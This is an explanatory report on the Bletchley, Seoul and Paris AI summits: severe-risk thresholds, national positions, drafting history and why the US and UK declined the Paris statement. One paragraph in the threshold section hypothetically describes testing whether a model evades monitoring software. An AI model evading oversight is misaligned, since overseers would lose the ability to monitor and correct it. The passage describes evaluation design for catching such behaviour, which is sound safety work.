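That explains why the paragraphs on severe risk omit it, but not why the whole statement does. The final statement covered energy and work, with ministers encouraging efficient data centres and retraining, but left out disinformation and bias, which came from the same session. South Korea's president certainly had not lost interest. In his *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (Yoon, 2024), he gave the digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes (realistic forgeries of people's faces and voices) as two examples of the growing concerns about AI.

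There is no comparable clue to why the statement omits cyberattacks. Tse argued for keeping them when he urged the session to reaffirm Bletchley's concern about disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity. He also recommended the "red lines" that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed in Beijing that March. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) lists these as autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. The Seoul statement contains close equivalents of all except power seeking and cyberattacks. This resemblance does not prove that the scientists influenced the ministers, since both groups were drawing on the same research.

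One possible explanation is that the ministers wanted dangers for which they could define a threshold. Hardly anyone makes biological weapons, so a model that enabled novices to make them would stand out. It is harder to say how much additional help from AI would be severe for attacks on computer networks, which criminals already carry out every day. This is a guess, and there is good reason to doubt it, because OpenAI had already included cybersecurity among the risks it rated by level in a policy of December 2023, despite this difficulty.

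### How a threshold works

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a model counts as severely dangerous unless someone adds safeguards. The ministers gave no example, so here is an invented one. Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI model, Model A, would help untrained people make a biological weapon.

Officials cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. A baseline group of 100 novices may use textbooks and the internet but no AI model, and 5 succeed. Another 100 novices use Model A with its safeguards switched off, so it answers every question, and 30 succeed. The model has raised the success rate by 25 percentage points.

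The government decided before the experiment that a gain of 15 points or more would be severe. Model A's gain is over that threshold. The company then turns on its safeguards, so the model refuses dangerous requests and staff close the accounts of people who keep making them. In a new group of 100 novices, only 8 succeed. The officials also test a weaker system, Model B, which has no safeguards.

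| Group of 100 novices | Successes | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 5 | none |
| Model A, safeguards off | 30 | 25 points |
| Model A, safeguards on | 8 | 3 points |
| Model B, no safeguards | 9 | 4 points |

Model A is much more dangerous than Model B, but a government that tested only the products on sale would find it slightly safer, based on a difference between 8 and 9 successes that could easily be chance. Model B cannot help much whatever anyone does to it, but the public depends on safeguards to limit the help Model A gives. If a thief copies Model A and removes the safeguards, or a user finds a way round its refusals, the gain may rise back towards 25 points.

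This is why the ministers wrote that thresholds should mark where risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". Officials would first measure what a model can do without safeguards, and then judge whether its safeguards are good enough. A company whose model crosses the threshold can keep the model but must maintain strong safeguards, while the maker of Model B does not need them.

The experiment cannot show that 15 points is the right limit. If 20 people a year tried to make the weapon, and succeeded as often as the volunteers did, one would succeed without AI and six with the unprotected Model A. Whether a society can tolerate five more successes a year depends on how many people each weapon might kill and how much danger the public will accept in exchange for the model's benefits. Science can help settle only the first of these questions. The ministers' list of possible criteria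 in paragraph 1.2 reflects some of these considerations. It includes foreseeable misuse, the setting in which people use a model, and its "reach", since a model with a hundred million users is available to more would-be attackers.

Evasion of oversight needs another kind of test, because the model itself does the evading. Testers might give it 1,000 tasks inside a sealed computer system and tell it to avoid the monitoring software. If it succeeds 600 times, it has the capability. They could then repeat the tasks without that instruction to measure its propensity, and might find that it avoids the software 4 times. A threshold based on propensity might let through a model that becomes dangerous after a later change in its training, while one based on capability would catch many models that behave well. The ministers included both "capability" and "propensity" in the statement and left the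 choice between them for later.

### The ministers planned thresholds but set none

Reports of the summit often overstate what the ministers agreed. Computer Weekly reported in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit* that 27 nations and the EU were "to set red lines on AI risk". The day after the summit, Saqib Bhatti, a British technology minister, told the House of Commons that countries had "agreed to set thresholds" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

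In paragraph W3, the ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to "identify thresholds" and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, but the statement contains no figure, test or level of danger. The ministers had the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. Even if they had succeeded, governments would still have had to consider the proposals, agree on them and decide what to do when a model crossed a threshold. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), accurately described the plan as an ambition to develop shared thresholds. Bhatti did add, a few sentences later, that countries would develop proposals for discussion.

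"Red line" is also the wrong term for what the ministers planned. A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, but a company could cross the ministers' threshold and still release its model with good safeguards. The confusion probably arose because 16 companies had separately promised the day before not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds of their own. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out "where risks become severe".

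The paragraph still went further than Bletchley. Governments said what kind of definition they wanted, with whom they would write it and roughly when, so others could later check whether they had written it as planned.

### What the two co-chairs wanted

The British government had a practical reason to want thresholds. Its AI Safety Institute tested models, but without an agreed threshold, nobody would know what a government should do about a result such as a model helping 30 novices out of 100. The institute was set up at the time of Bletchley, and by May 2024 it had tested advanced models before their release and published its first full results. It had an agreement to work with its American counterpart and was about to open an office in San Francisco. The ministers' paragraphs on outside evaluation and shared testing guidelines suited its work.

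Thresholds were also familiar to the companies. The British press release said that leading developers would publish plans for measuring the risks of their models "unless they have already done so". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had issued a policy in September 2023 that requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI issued its own three months later. Ministers were proposing an international version of what two of the best-known developers had already adopted, which made it less controversial than a new idea would have been. The companies also had more experience of setting thresholds than most of the governments hoping to agree on them.

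Wang Yun-jong, a South Korean deputy national security adviser, said his country would add innovation and inclusivity to the summit's agenda alongside safety, and discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks "in a balanced manner". Innovation meant research, investment and the growth of AI industries. Inclusivity meant that people should share in the benefits wherever they live and whatever they earn. The leaders adopted safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", and the ministers used them as the main headings of their statement.

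These priorities predated the summits. President Yoon Suk Yeol had promoted global rules for digital technology in New York in 2022 and in Paris in 2023, and his government's Digital Bill of Rights of September 2023 included safety and innovation among its five principles. Park Sang-ook, the president's senior secretary for science and technology, also hoped the summit would help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI countries, according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. South Korea wanted to sell AI and the chips that run it, so it had little reason to host a meeting only about danger.

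The British government and a South Korean newspaper presented the same statement differently. The British press release led with severe risks and thresholds. The Asia Business Daily put low-power AI chips in its headline, and its four-point summary covered preparation for all AI risks, access to resources, efficient chips and data centres, and fair sharing of benefits, but not weapons or thresholds. The British release also quoted the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, on low-power chips. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* concluded that South Korea had succeeded in broadening the discussion and had brought its ideas on energy-efficient semiconductors into the text.

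Some observers complained that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual among many meetings on AI, and *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, found "some merit" in this criticism. It fits the leaders' declaration, where the three goals leave little room for any particular danger, better than it fits the Ministerial Statement. The Ministerial Statement covers safety first, in six paragraphs, against four for innovation and three for inclusivity, and its passages on severe risk are more precise than anything in the Bletchley text. Adding new goals did not require governments to be vague about weapons or loss of control. The broader programme may have displaced disinformation from the safety risks, but nothing suggests that it displaced cyberattacks.

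### China took part but did not endorse the statement

The hosts invited China to the ministers' meeting but not to the leaders' session. The British government reported that China attended in person and joined the discussions on AI safety. But MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported on the day that China was not part of the agreements, and no official list of endorsers includes China. Of the 19 governments that the Japanese ministry listed as main participants, only China did not adopt the statement.

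Some accounts wrongly say that China signed the ministerial statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, for example, wrote that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements". The mistake may have arisen because a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign the companies' safety commitments.

Accounts of the summit record no public explanation from China. It seems unlikely to have objected to the subject in general, since it had endorsed the Bletchley wording on misuse and control. In January 2024 its premier, Li Qiang, called human control over AI a red line, according to Concordia AI. That September, a Chinese standards committee published a framework that discussed biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control, all risks that ministers had discussed in Seoul or named at Bletchley.

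The form of the agreement is a more plausible obstacle. In their preamble, the ministers built on three priorities "discussed on day 1", when China was not in the meeting. They also gave AI safety institutes a "unique role" in cooperation, but China had no national institute at the time and was not in the network of institutes that the leaders had launched the day before. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reports private speculation that the organisers preferred like-minded partners, or that China had been slow to create a suitable body. It concludes that the story "remains unclear". This speculation is about China's absence from the network, and there is even less information about the Ministerial Statement.

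China, one of the two leading AI powers, did not join the statement, so it is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than the Bletchley Declaration. Freshfields observed that a group of Western-allied democracies had signed most of the Seoul texts. This is true of the leaders' declaration, but India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also supported the ministers' statement. Governments with very different political systems still agreed on a precise description of severe risks.

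## The Paris statement of February 2025

On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, the French president's office released the summit's main text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. China, which had stayed out of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, endorsed the Paris statement along with 57 other countries. The statement names only one risk, to the reliability of public information. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or thresholds, and it does not use the term "frontier AI".

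### Six priorities and one risk

In the third of the statement's six paragraphs, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) reproduces with the rest, the governments affirmed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that it is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- encouraging uses that are good for workers and bring sustainable growth
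- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The priority that includes the word "safe" lists general values and names no danger. The statement uses "safe" or "safety" six times, once in the Bletchley summit's name, and never next to a particular hazard.

Safety is the main subject only of paragraph 5, where the governments wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". British officials had argued similarly in 2023 that people would lose those benefits if they stopped trusting the technology. The governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety but only noted the voluntary commitments launched there. Diplomats use "note" to acknowledge something without supporting it, so the governments were warmer about the meetings than about the promises that came out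 of them.

At the end of the paragraph, the signatories promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Governments had named disinformation at Bletchley and left it out in Seoul, so the Paris statement restored it under the broader term "information integrity". In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the reference but objected that it included no concrete measures. The wording of the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is slightly more tentative, referring to risks that AI "could" pose to information. It is a translation from English, so the difference probably has no diplomatic meaning.

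### Access, competition, jobs and energy

The governments gave the most space to the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to digital technology. Their main measure was a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support shared resources such as data, computing power and training. Its founders were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. This went further than the Bletchley declaration, which welcomed efforts to help developing countries but launched no joint project. However, the Paris statement includes no budget for the platform. Italy approved the text but put off deciding whether to join the platform because "there are not enough details about it available to date", according to the Council of the European Union.

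The governments mentioned market concentration, the dominance of a few companies, only briefly in the priority on innovation and proposed no specific measure to address it. On jobs, they agreed to create a network of observatories to study how AI changes workplaces and training. They also hoped AI would improve productivity and working conditions, so they treated its effect on employment as an opportunity at least as much as a danger.

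On energy, they welcomed another observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to study how much power AI uses. They said the subject was being discussed "at a Summit for the first time and in a multi-stakeholder format". That claim is doubtful, because energy use was on the ministers' programme in Seoul and the ministers' statement had encouraged efficient data centres.

All four concerns can arise even when a model works as intended and nobody abuses it. Such a model can still put translators out of work, use a great deal of electricity and enrich one company in California. In Paris, governments mostly wrote about how to share the benefits and harms of AI that works as intended.

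### From the 2024 agenda to the final text

France settled the broad agenda long before a draft leaked. Working groups had been preparing the summit since June 2024 along five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and governance. The Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a note from France to other EU governments on 26 November, describes these tracks. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, led the preparations with five thematic envoys.

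The French note listed more dangers than the later statement. It mentioned misinformation, discrimination caused by biased systems, threats to citizens' rights, "malicious use", a lack of transparency and a wider digital divide, but not loss of control or biological weapons. It also proposed open-source tools to defend against cyberattacks. But the three areas France chose as possible sources of the summit's main results were open and inclusive AI, sustainable AI, and global governance. Severe risks were already missing from those priorities eleven weeks before the summit.

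The next surviving text is a draft dated 30 January 2025, which Transformer's *Leaked* published in full. It is almost identical to the final statement. A third copy, which the Council of the European Union sent to member states on 7 February, differs from both in one sentence.

| Passage | Draft of 30 January | EU copy of 7 February | Text of 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
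| Existing work on governance (paragraph 4) | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | As on 30 January |
| Limit to civil uses of AI | No footnote in the published copy | Footnote | Footnote |
| Founders of the public interest platform | Not named | Not named | Footnote with nine countries |
| Dialogue with companies and civil society | No reference to earlier UN work | No reference to earlier UN work | Footnote citing the World Summit on the Information Society |
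| Trust, safety and information integrity (paragraph 5) | Same wording | Same wording | Same wording |

Oddly, the sentence about mapping in paragraph 4 appears only in the middle version, and the final text returns to the January wording. France and the EU may have been working from parallel drafts. The EU's cover note of 7 February mentions only "a minor update in the title", so member states seem to have approved a text containing one sentence that is not in the published statement.

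The sentence had some basis in fact. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months and mapped the areas that AI governance should cover. Its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described this work in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group also reviewed existing initiatives, using what organisations reported about themselves, but its rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they could not verify the reports. That may be why the hosts preferred not to publicise the mapping, although nobody has confirmed this.

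More important changes had come earlier in the negotiations. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that the latest drafts were less ambitious on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. They also gave more prominence to the United Nations and less to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. EU governments took part in the negotiations, and the Austrian Parliament's register lists written comments Austria made on 31 January.

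Nobody has published a draft from before 30 January, so it is impossible to tell whether the statement ever included severe risks. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, wrote that the American delegation had objected to references to existential risk, but none of the three known versions contains such a reference. The Americans may have objected to an earlier draft or to something outside the statement, or Torchio may be mistaken. The surviving documents do show that nobody removed a severe risk from the text in the final twelve days.

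### French views on regulation and risk

The French government had doubts about regulating powerful models well before it planned a summit. On 18 November 2023, seventeen days after the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was then in final negotiations. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three countries wanted a code of conduct, rather than rules in the Act, for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Under their proposal, authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches.

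The three governments argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". At Bletchley, the same governments had linked potentially catastrophic harm to the models' capabilities. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a dangerous capability does no harm until someone or something uses it. But a government that holds the first view would inspect the hospitals and banks that use AI, while one that holds the second would want to test models before their release.

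In March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which the government appointed and Bouverot co-chaired, published its national strategy, *AI* (2024). Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, found that the commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. The commission suspected that others were using those risks to justify rules that large American companies could afford to follow but smaller rivals could not. It also criticised an American order that made computing providers report when foreigners trained powerful models, because it saw the order as a way to slow foreign competitors and spy on them.

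According to Pouget, the commission instead emphasised concentration of power over AI, disruption of work, and the erasure of languages and cultures. Eleven months later, governments in Paris wrote about market concentration, labour markets and linguistic diversity. This overlap is the best available evidence that the host's views shaped the statement.

Bouverot's public remarks mostly fit this account. She told AFP before the summit that "we don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", according to a report carried by The News International. Transformer reported that she had called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, but her remark about evidence concerned only systems escaping human control. In an article dated 14 February, three days after the statement appeared, Bouverot (2025) wrote that AI had raised fears of "a loss of control",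 as well as worries about concentrated power, jobs and the environment. The statement addresses each of these in some way except loss of control. The organiser knew about that concern, so its omission was not an oversight.

### Industry and investment

France also had companies to promote. Its best-known AI start-up, Mistral, competes partly by releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Pouget reported that Mistral was valued at $2 billion and cited a Stanford index that ranked France third for notable models, behind the United States and China. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018 and saw it as a way for Europe to avoid depending on the United States or China.

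The governments stated that preference in the first paragraph, describing their solutions as "focusing on open AI models" that comply with national rules. The Paris text recommends open models without mentioning the worry raised at Bletchley that no company can withdraw them. Pouget warned in July 2024 that France would have to convince others that its concerns were genuine and not just a way to protect its own would-be champions. France could have had both motives, since it could sincerely believe that American dominance was dangerous and also profit from ending it.

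Macron was open about the summit's commercial purpose. In his speech on the first evening (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*), he announced €109 billion of private investment in France from French and foreign sources, much of it for data centres. He told the investors they had to "choose Europe and France for AI" and that "this is exactly what this summit is about". He also promised to simplify rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world". Regulation and the public interest would be topics for the next day's meeting of leaders.

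Macron's main argument was cheap, clean electricity. More than 75% of French power was nuclear, the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, and officials had identified 35 sites for data centres. A country with spare low-carbon electricity gains if customers start to ask how much carbon their AI emits, so the statement's passage on energy suited France's commercial interests. In that passage, the governments wrote that they wanted to "foster investments for sustainable AI systems", which matched what Macron was offering.

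The €109 billion was a set of commitments for the following years. Macron said it matched recent American announcements, relative to the size of the two markets. He was probably thinking of Stargate, a plan announced in January by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend about $500 billion over four years. The European Commission announced its own figure of €200 billion at the summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* breaks this down into €150 billion pledged by companies and investors and €50 billion from the Commission.

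### DeepSeek, broad participation and India

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to rival the best American ones at much lower cost. The Assemblée nationale's record of a parliamentary hearing describes Stargate, DeepSeek and the Paris investments as successive moves in one contest, and concludes that France and Europe had kept up. DeepSeek's success suited the French argument because it suggested that a latecomer with less money than the Americans could still compete. A year later in New Delhi, Bouverot still cited DeepSeek and Stargate as signs of "fierce" competition, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale*.

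However, DeepSeek's new model cannot explain why the statement left out severe risks. France had chosen the summit's five tracks by June 2024 and its three main areas by November, and EU officials discussed a draft on 14 January, before the model made headlines. The release probably made investors and leaders keener on a summit about growth, but France had already decided to hold one.

France also wanted a much larger meeting. CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with a limit of 100 people at Bletchley, and said the size made consensus much harder. In Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that when so many countries draft a text, the search for a common denominator often produces platitudes.

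The list of endorsers gives this explanation for the missing risks little support, though it sounds plausible. Of the 58 countries, 22 had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at that summit, and New Zealand had joined later. The EU had endorsed it on behalf of 21 more of its members. Mexico had accepted the Seoul ministers' wording on weapons and evasion of oversight. The other 13, including Norway, Monaco and the Vatican, had never accepted a summit text naming severe dangers, but there is no public sign that any of them objected to one. France could very likely have secured agreement on a sentence about severe risks if it had wanted one.

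India's part as co-chair is harder to assess, because no document identifies a line in the statement that India requested. Macron said that he and Prime Minister Narendra Modi shared a belief in AI "at the service of humanity" and wanted to work in an open world with American, Chinese and Indian companies. An Indian official co-chaired the governance group, and India helped to found the public interest platform. A text led by France and India was also less likely to look like a project of Washington or Beijing. But the French note of November 2024, which does not mention India as co-chair, had already proposed the platform and promised attention to the needs of the Global South.

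### Missed opportunity or correction

The harshest criticism came from people worried about the most capable systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on severe AI risks, told Davies that the statement lacked substance and was "a step backwards". His institute had urged countries not to sign. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, another campaign group, had already described the leaked draft as "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

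The text confirms what they said about severe risks. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. The final version has nothing concrete on them either, and it doesn't mention the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals for before the French summit. Yoshua Bengio, who had led a scientific report on AI risks published just before the meeting, discussed those risks that week, but at the side events, according to CSIS.

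Miotti's claim goes too far if "AI risk" includes less dramatic dangers, since two sets of observatories and a promise on information integrity are modest action. Amodei wanted more focus on keeping democracies in the lead, as well as on risks and economic change. The statement could hardly have provided the first of these, because China would not have endorsed a text about staying ahead of it.

*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, called the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. That is a fair description of the statement as a plan for future work, but the governments praised Bletchley and Seoul, and none of them withdrew from what it had endorsed there.

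The fullest defence of the statement is an article published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. It argues that Paris moved the debate from speculative long-term risks to "immediate, tangible issues like innovation, jobs, and public good", and praises a "strong call" to avoid market concentration. This is partly right. The statement covers work, energy and the public interest more than the earlier summit statements did, and the critics of Bletchley had asked for attention to workers.

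But the same critics had also asked for attention to biased and discriminatory systems, and the Paris statement is weaker on those than the Bletchley Declaration, which covered bias, privacy and fairness. The Paris text does not contain the words "bias", "privacy", "fairness" or "discrimination". It lists human rights and consumer protection among subjects for "global reflection". The "strong call" on market concentration is half a clause and includes no measure.

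The statement dropped remote dangers without putting present ones in their place, and people with no particular interest in catastrophe noticed. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that it did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Galissaire thought its endorsers had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights, though she welcomed the energy observatory. In *AI Summit*, ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, accused decision-makers of putting rapid development ahead of protections for people.

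"Speculative" also doesn't describe all the risks that disappeared. It fits loss of control, which participants at Bletchley themselves thought was beyond the systems of 2023, but not cyberattacks, which France itself had proposed tools against in November.

The article treats the choice of "statement" over "declaration" as a sign of a deliberate reduction in ambition. This argument is weak because the official French title is *Déclaration* and the most specific text from Seoul was a ministerial statement.

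Defenders have a better case when they say the summit gave poorer countries more of a voice. Seven African countries and the African Union Commission endorsed the Paris statement, compared with three African countries at Bletchley. Five of the platform's nine founders are outside Europe. The statement also refers to the African Union's AI strategy and to planned UN bodies in which every country can take part. But 21 of the 36 countries on the Paris list but not the original Bletchley list belong to the EU, so the gain for poorer countries is smaller than the total increase.

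Poorer countries could have been heard without dropping the severe risks. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which named those risks. The Paris statement could have mentioned biological weapons without taking anything away from the platform or the capacity-building. Not all the governments that signed it were satisfied. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits because this one had produced so little.

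### Why the counts of endorsers differ

The Élysée's first list, released on 11 February, has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names only 57 countries. The other 15 are a mix of organisations, including the United Nations, the European Commission, the French university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face.

A later list, in both the Canadian and the French copies, has 60 entries. It omits the second Estonia, adds Cambodia and keeps only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. The other 58 entries are countries, which matches the mistaken total on the first list. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives the number of countries, 58, while Torchio counts every entry and reports 60 "actors".

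The figure of 61 is harder to explain. CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs", which suggests a list with one more entry. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed the figure to the Élysée but described all 61 as countries, which does not match either list. Reporters Without Borders gave 62 signatories. Late additions or different ways of counting the EU could explain the higher totals. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom is on any of the lists.

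## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and both Seoul texts, so their absence from the list of Paris signatories dominated news coverage of the summit. Many reports presented it as a joint refusal. CSIS concluded that the two countries had declined "for very different reasons". The evidence mostly supports this, although the American government never formally explained its decision and the British explanation was short and vague.

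### Vance's speech

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, and sent his vice-president, JD Vance, to lead the American delegation. Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second day. He did not mention the Paris statement, according to the full transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The speech is therefore good evidence of what the administration thought about AI, but only indirect evidence of why it refused to sign.

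Vance opened by saying he would talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, the theme of the first summit. He thought that conferences on new technology were often too averse to risk and that AI called for the opposite attitude. He said countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", and cited two EU laws. He said that small firms faced endless compliance costs or massive fines under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and that some had blocked European users. He complained that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, made American companies police "so-called misinformation". Neither law deals with the severe risks that governments had named at Bletchley and Seoul.

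Vance was suspicious of companies that ask for safety rules. He said the loudest demands for regulation often came from firms that already dominated the market, and that governments should ask whether a rule would help the public or the firm. The French government's AI commission had voiced much the same suspicion in 2024, so on this point Vance was closer to his hosts than his tone suggested. The suspicion is a good reason to check who gains from a proposed rule, but a rule that benefits a company can still address a real danger.

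When Vance complained of "ideological bias", he meant AI that promotes a political agenda, and he gave the example of image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments had used "bias" to mean AI treating people unfairly, for instance when they apply for a job or a home. Vance promised that American systems would never restrict free speech and said that people could be trusted to judge information for themselves. The only risk named in the Paris statement was to information integrity, a subject on which he plainly distrusted governments, though no one has reported that the Americans objected to that sentence.

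Vance did think AI could be dangerous in the hands of hostile states. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", and told other governments that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named no country, but he was obviously referring to China, which endorsed the statement that day. Vance worried about rival governments, whereas ministers in Seoul had worried about terrorists and other non-state actors. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

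Near the end he added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He left before President Macron's closing address, according to DW. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Macron defended further regulation, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward".

### What the Americans reportedly disliked in the text

The United States declined to explain why it did not sign, according to the Law Gazette, so the evidence about its objections to particular words comes from journalists and unnamed officials. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* reported on 10 February that the United States was unlikely to sign the draft as it stood. Officials had written that draft with input from the Biden administration, which had left office three weeks earlier.

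The reports give two American objections to the statement. heise's *AI summit in Paris*, citing Politico, said that the Americans opposed the language about "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of a Financial Times article, cited an official from a signatory country who was at the talks and said that language about multilateralism had put the United States off. Neither report quoted an American. The official's account fits the statement, which listed strengthening international cooperation on governance as one of its six priorities.

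The objection to "inclusive" and "sustainable" is believable even without a named source. Transformer had predicted it when it published the leaked draft. Jeni Tennison, who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that the refusal was unsurprising because the US administration blacklisted such terms. The University of Oxford commentary *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggested that some people might see the call for inclusive AI and international frameworks as the kind of ideological bias Vance had attacked. Both words were in the statement's title, so France could not have met the objection with a small edit.

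The US government's position changed more than the summit texts did. In Seoul, under Biden, the United States had accepted "inclusivity" as one of the summit's three goals. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that Vance's speech was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the previous administration.

None of these reports mentions existential risk, so Torchio's claim that the Americans objected to references to it remains without support.

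### Britain's explanation

A British government spokesperson said that the government "agreed with much of" the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, added that the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

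Ministers kept to this explanation. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated both complaints to the House of Lords two weeks later, and Twycross (2025) used almost the same words in a letter in July. The repetition shows that the government had an agreed line, but nobody said which questions about national security were missing or what would have made the governance passage clear enough. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

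Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, gave the most informative account. She told Parliament in March that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but had not reached agreement on every part of the declaration (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). If that is right, British officials asked for different wording and did not get it. She did not say what they had proposed or who had resisted.

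The complaint about security fits the contents of the Paris statement, which left out both the severe risks that Britain had helped to name in Seoul and the plan for thresholds. The statement's limit to civil uses of AI does not explain these omissions, because terrorists and criminals are not armed forces, and earlier summits had discussed them under what the footnote describes as the same approach.

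However, a person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". A text can be too restrictive on one subject and too weak on another, but ministers never said in public that this one was too restrictive.

### What Britain signed instead

The other agreements Britain supported at the summit help to show what it did not object to. The prime minister's spokesperson said that Britain had joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity, according to The Guardian. The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* also lists the United Kingdom among the members, which include France, Germany, Kenya and South Korea. The British government was therefore willing to endorse the word "sustainable", one of those that the Americans reportedly rejected.

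The cybersecurity text was probably *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), an analysis that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, prepared for the summit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and other partners co-signed it. It covered cyber risk, which the main statement did not mention.

Sources disagree on whether Britain signed a third agreement, on AI's impact on the workforce. Clark said it had, but Twycross mentioned only the agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that neither Britain nor the United States had signed the summit's statements on labour or on military AI. Clark may have been referring to a different document about work.

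### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On 14 February, three days after the UK refused to sign, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the dangers the institute would study and says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

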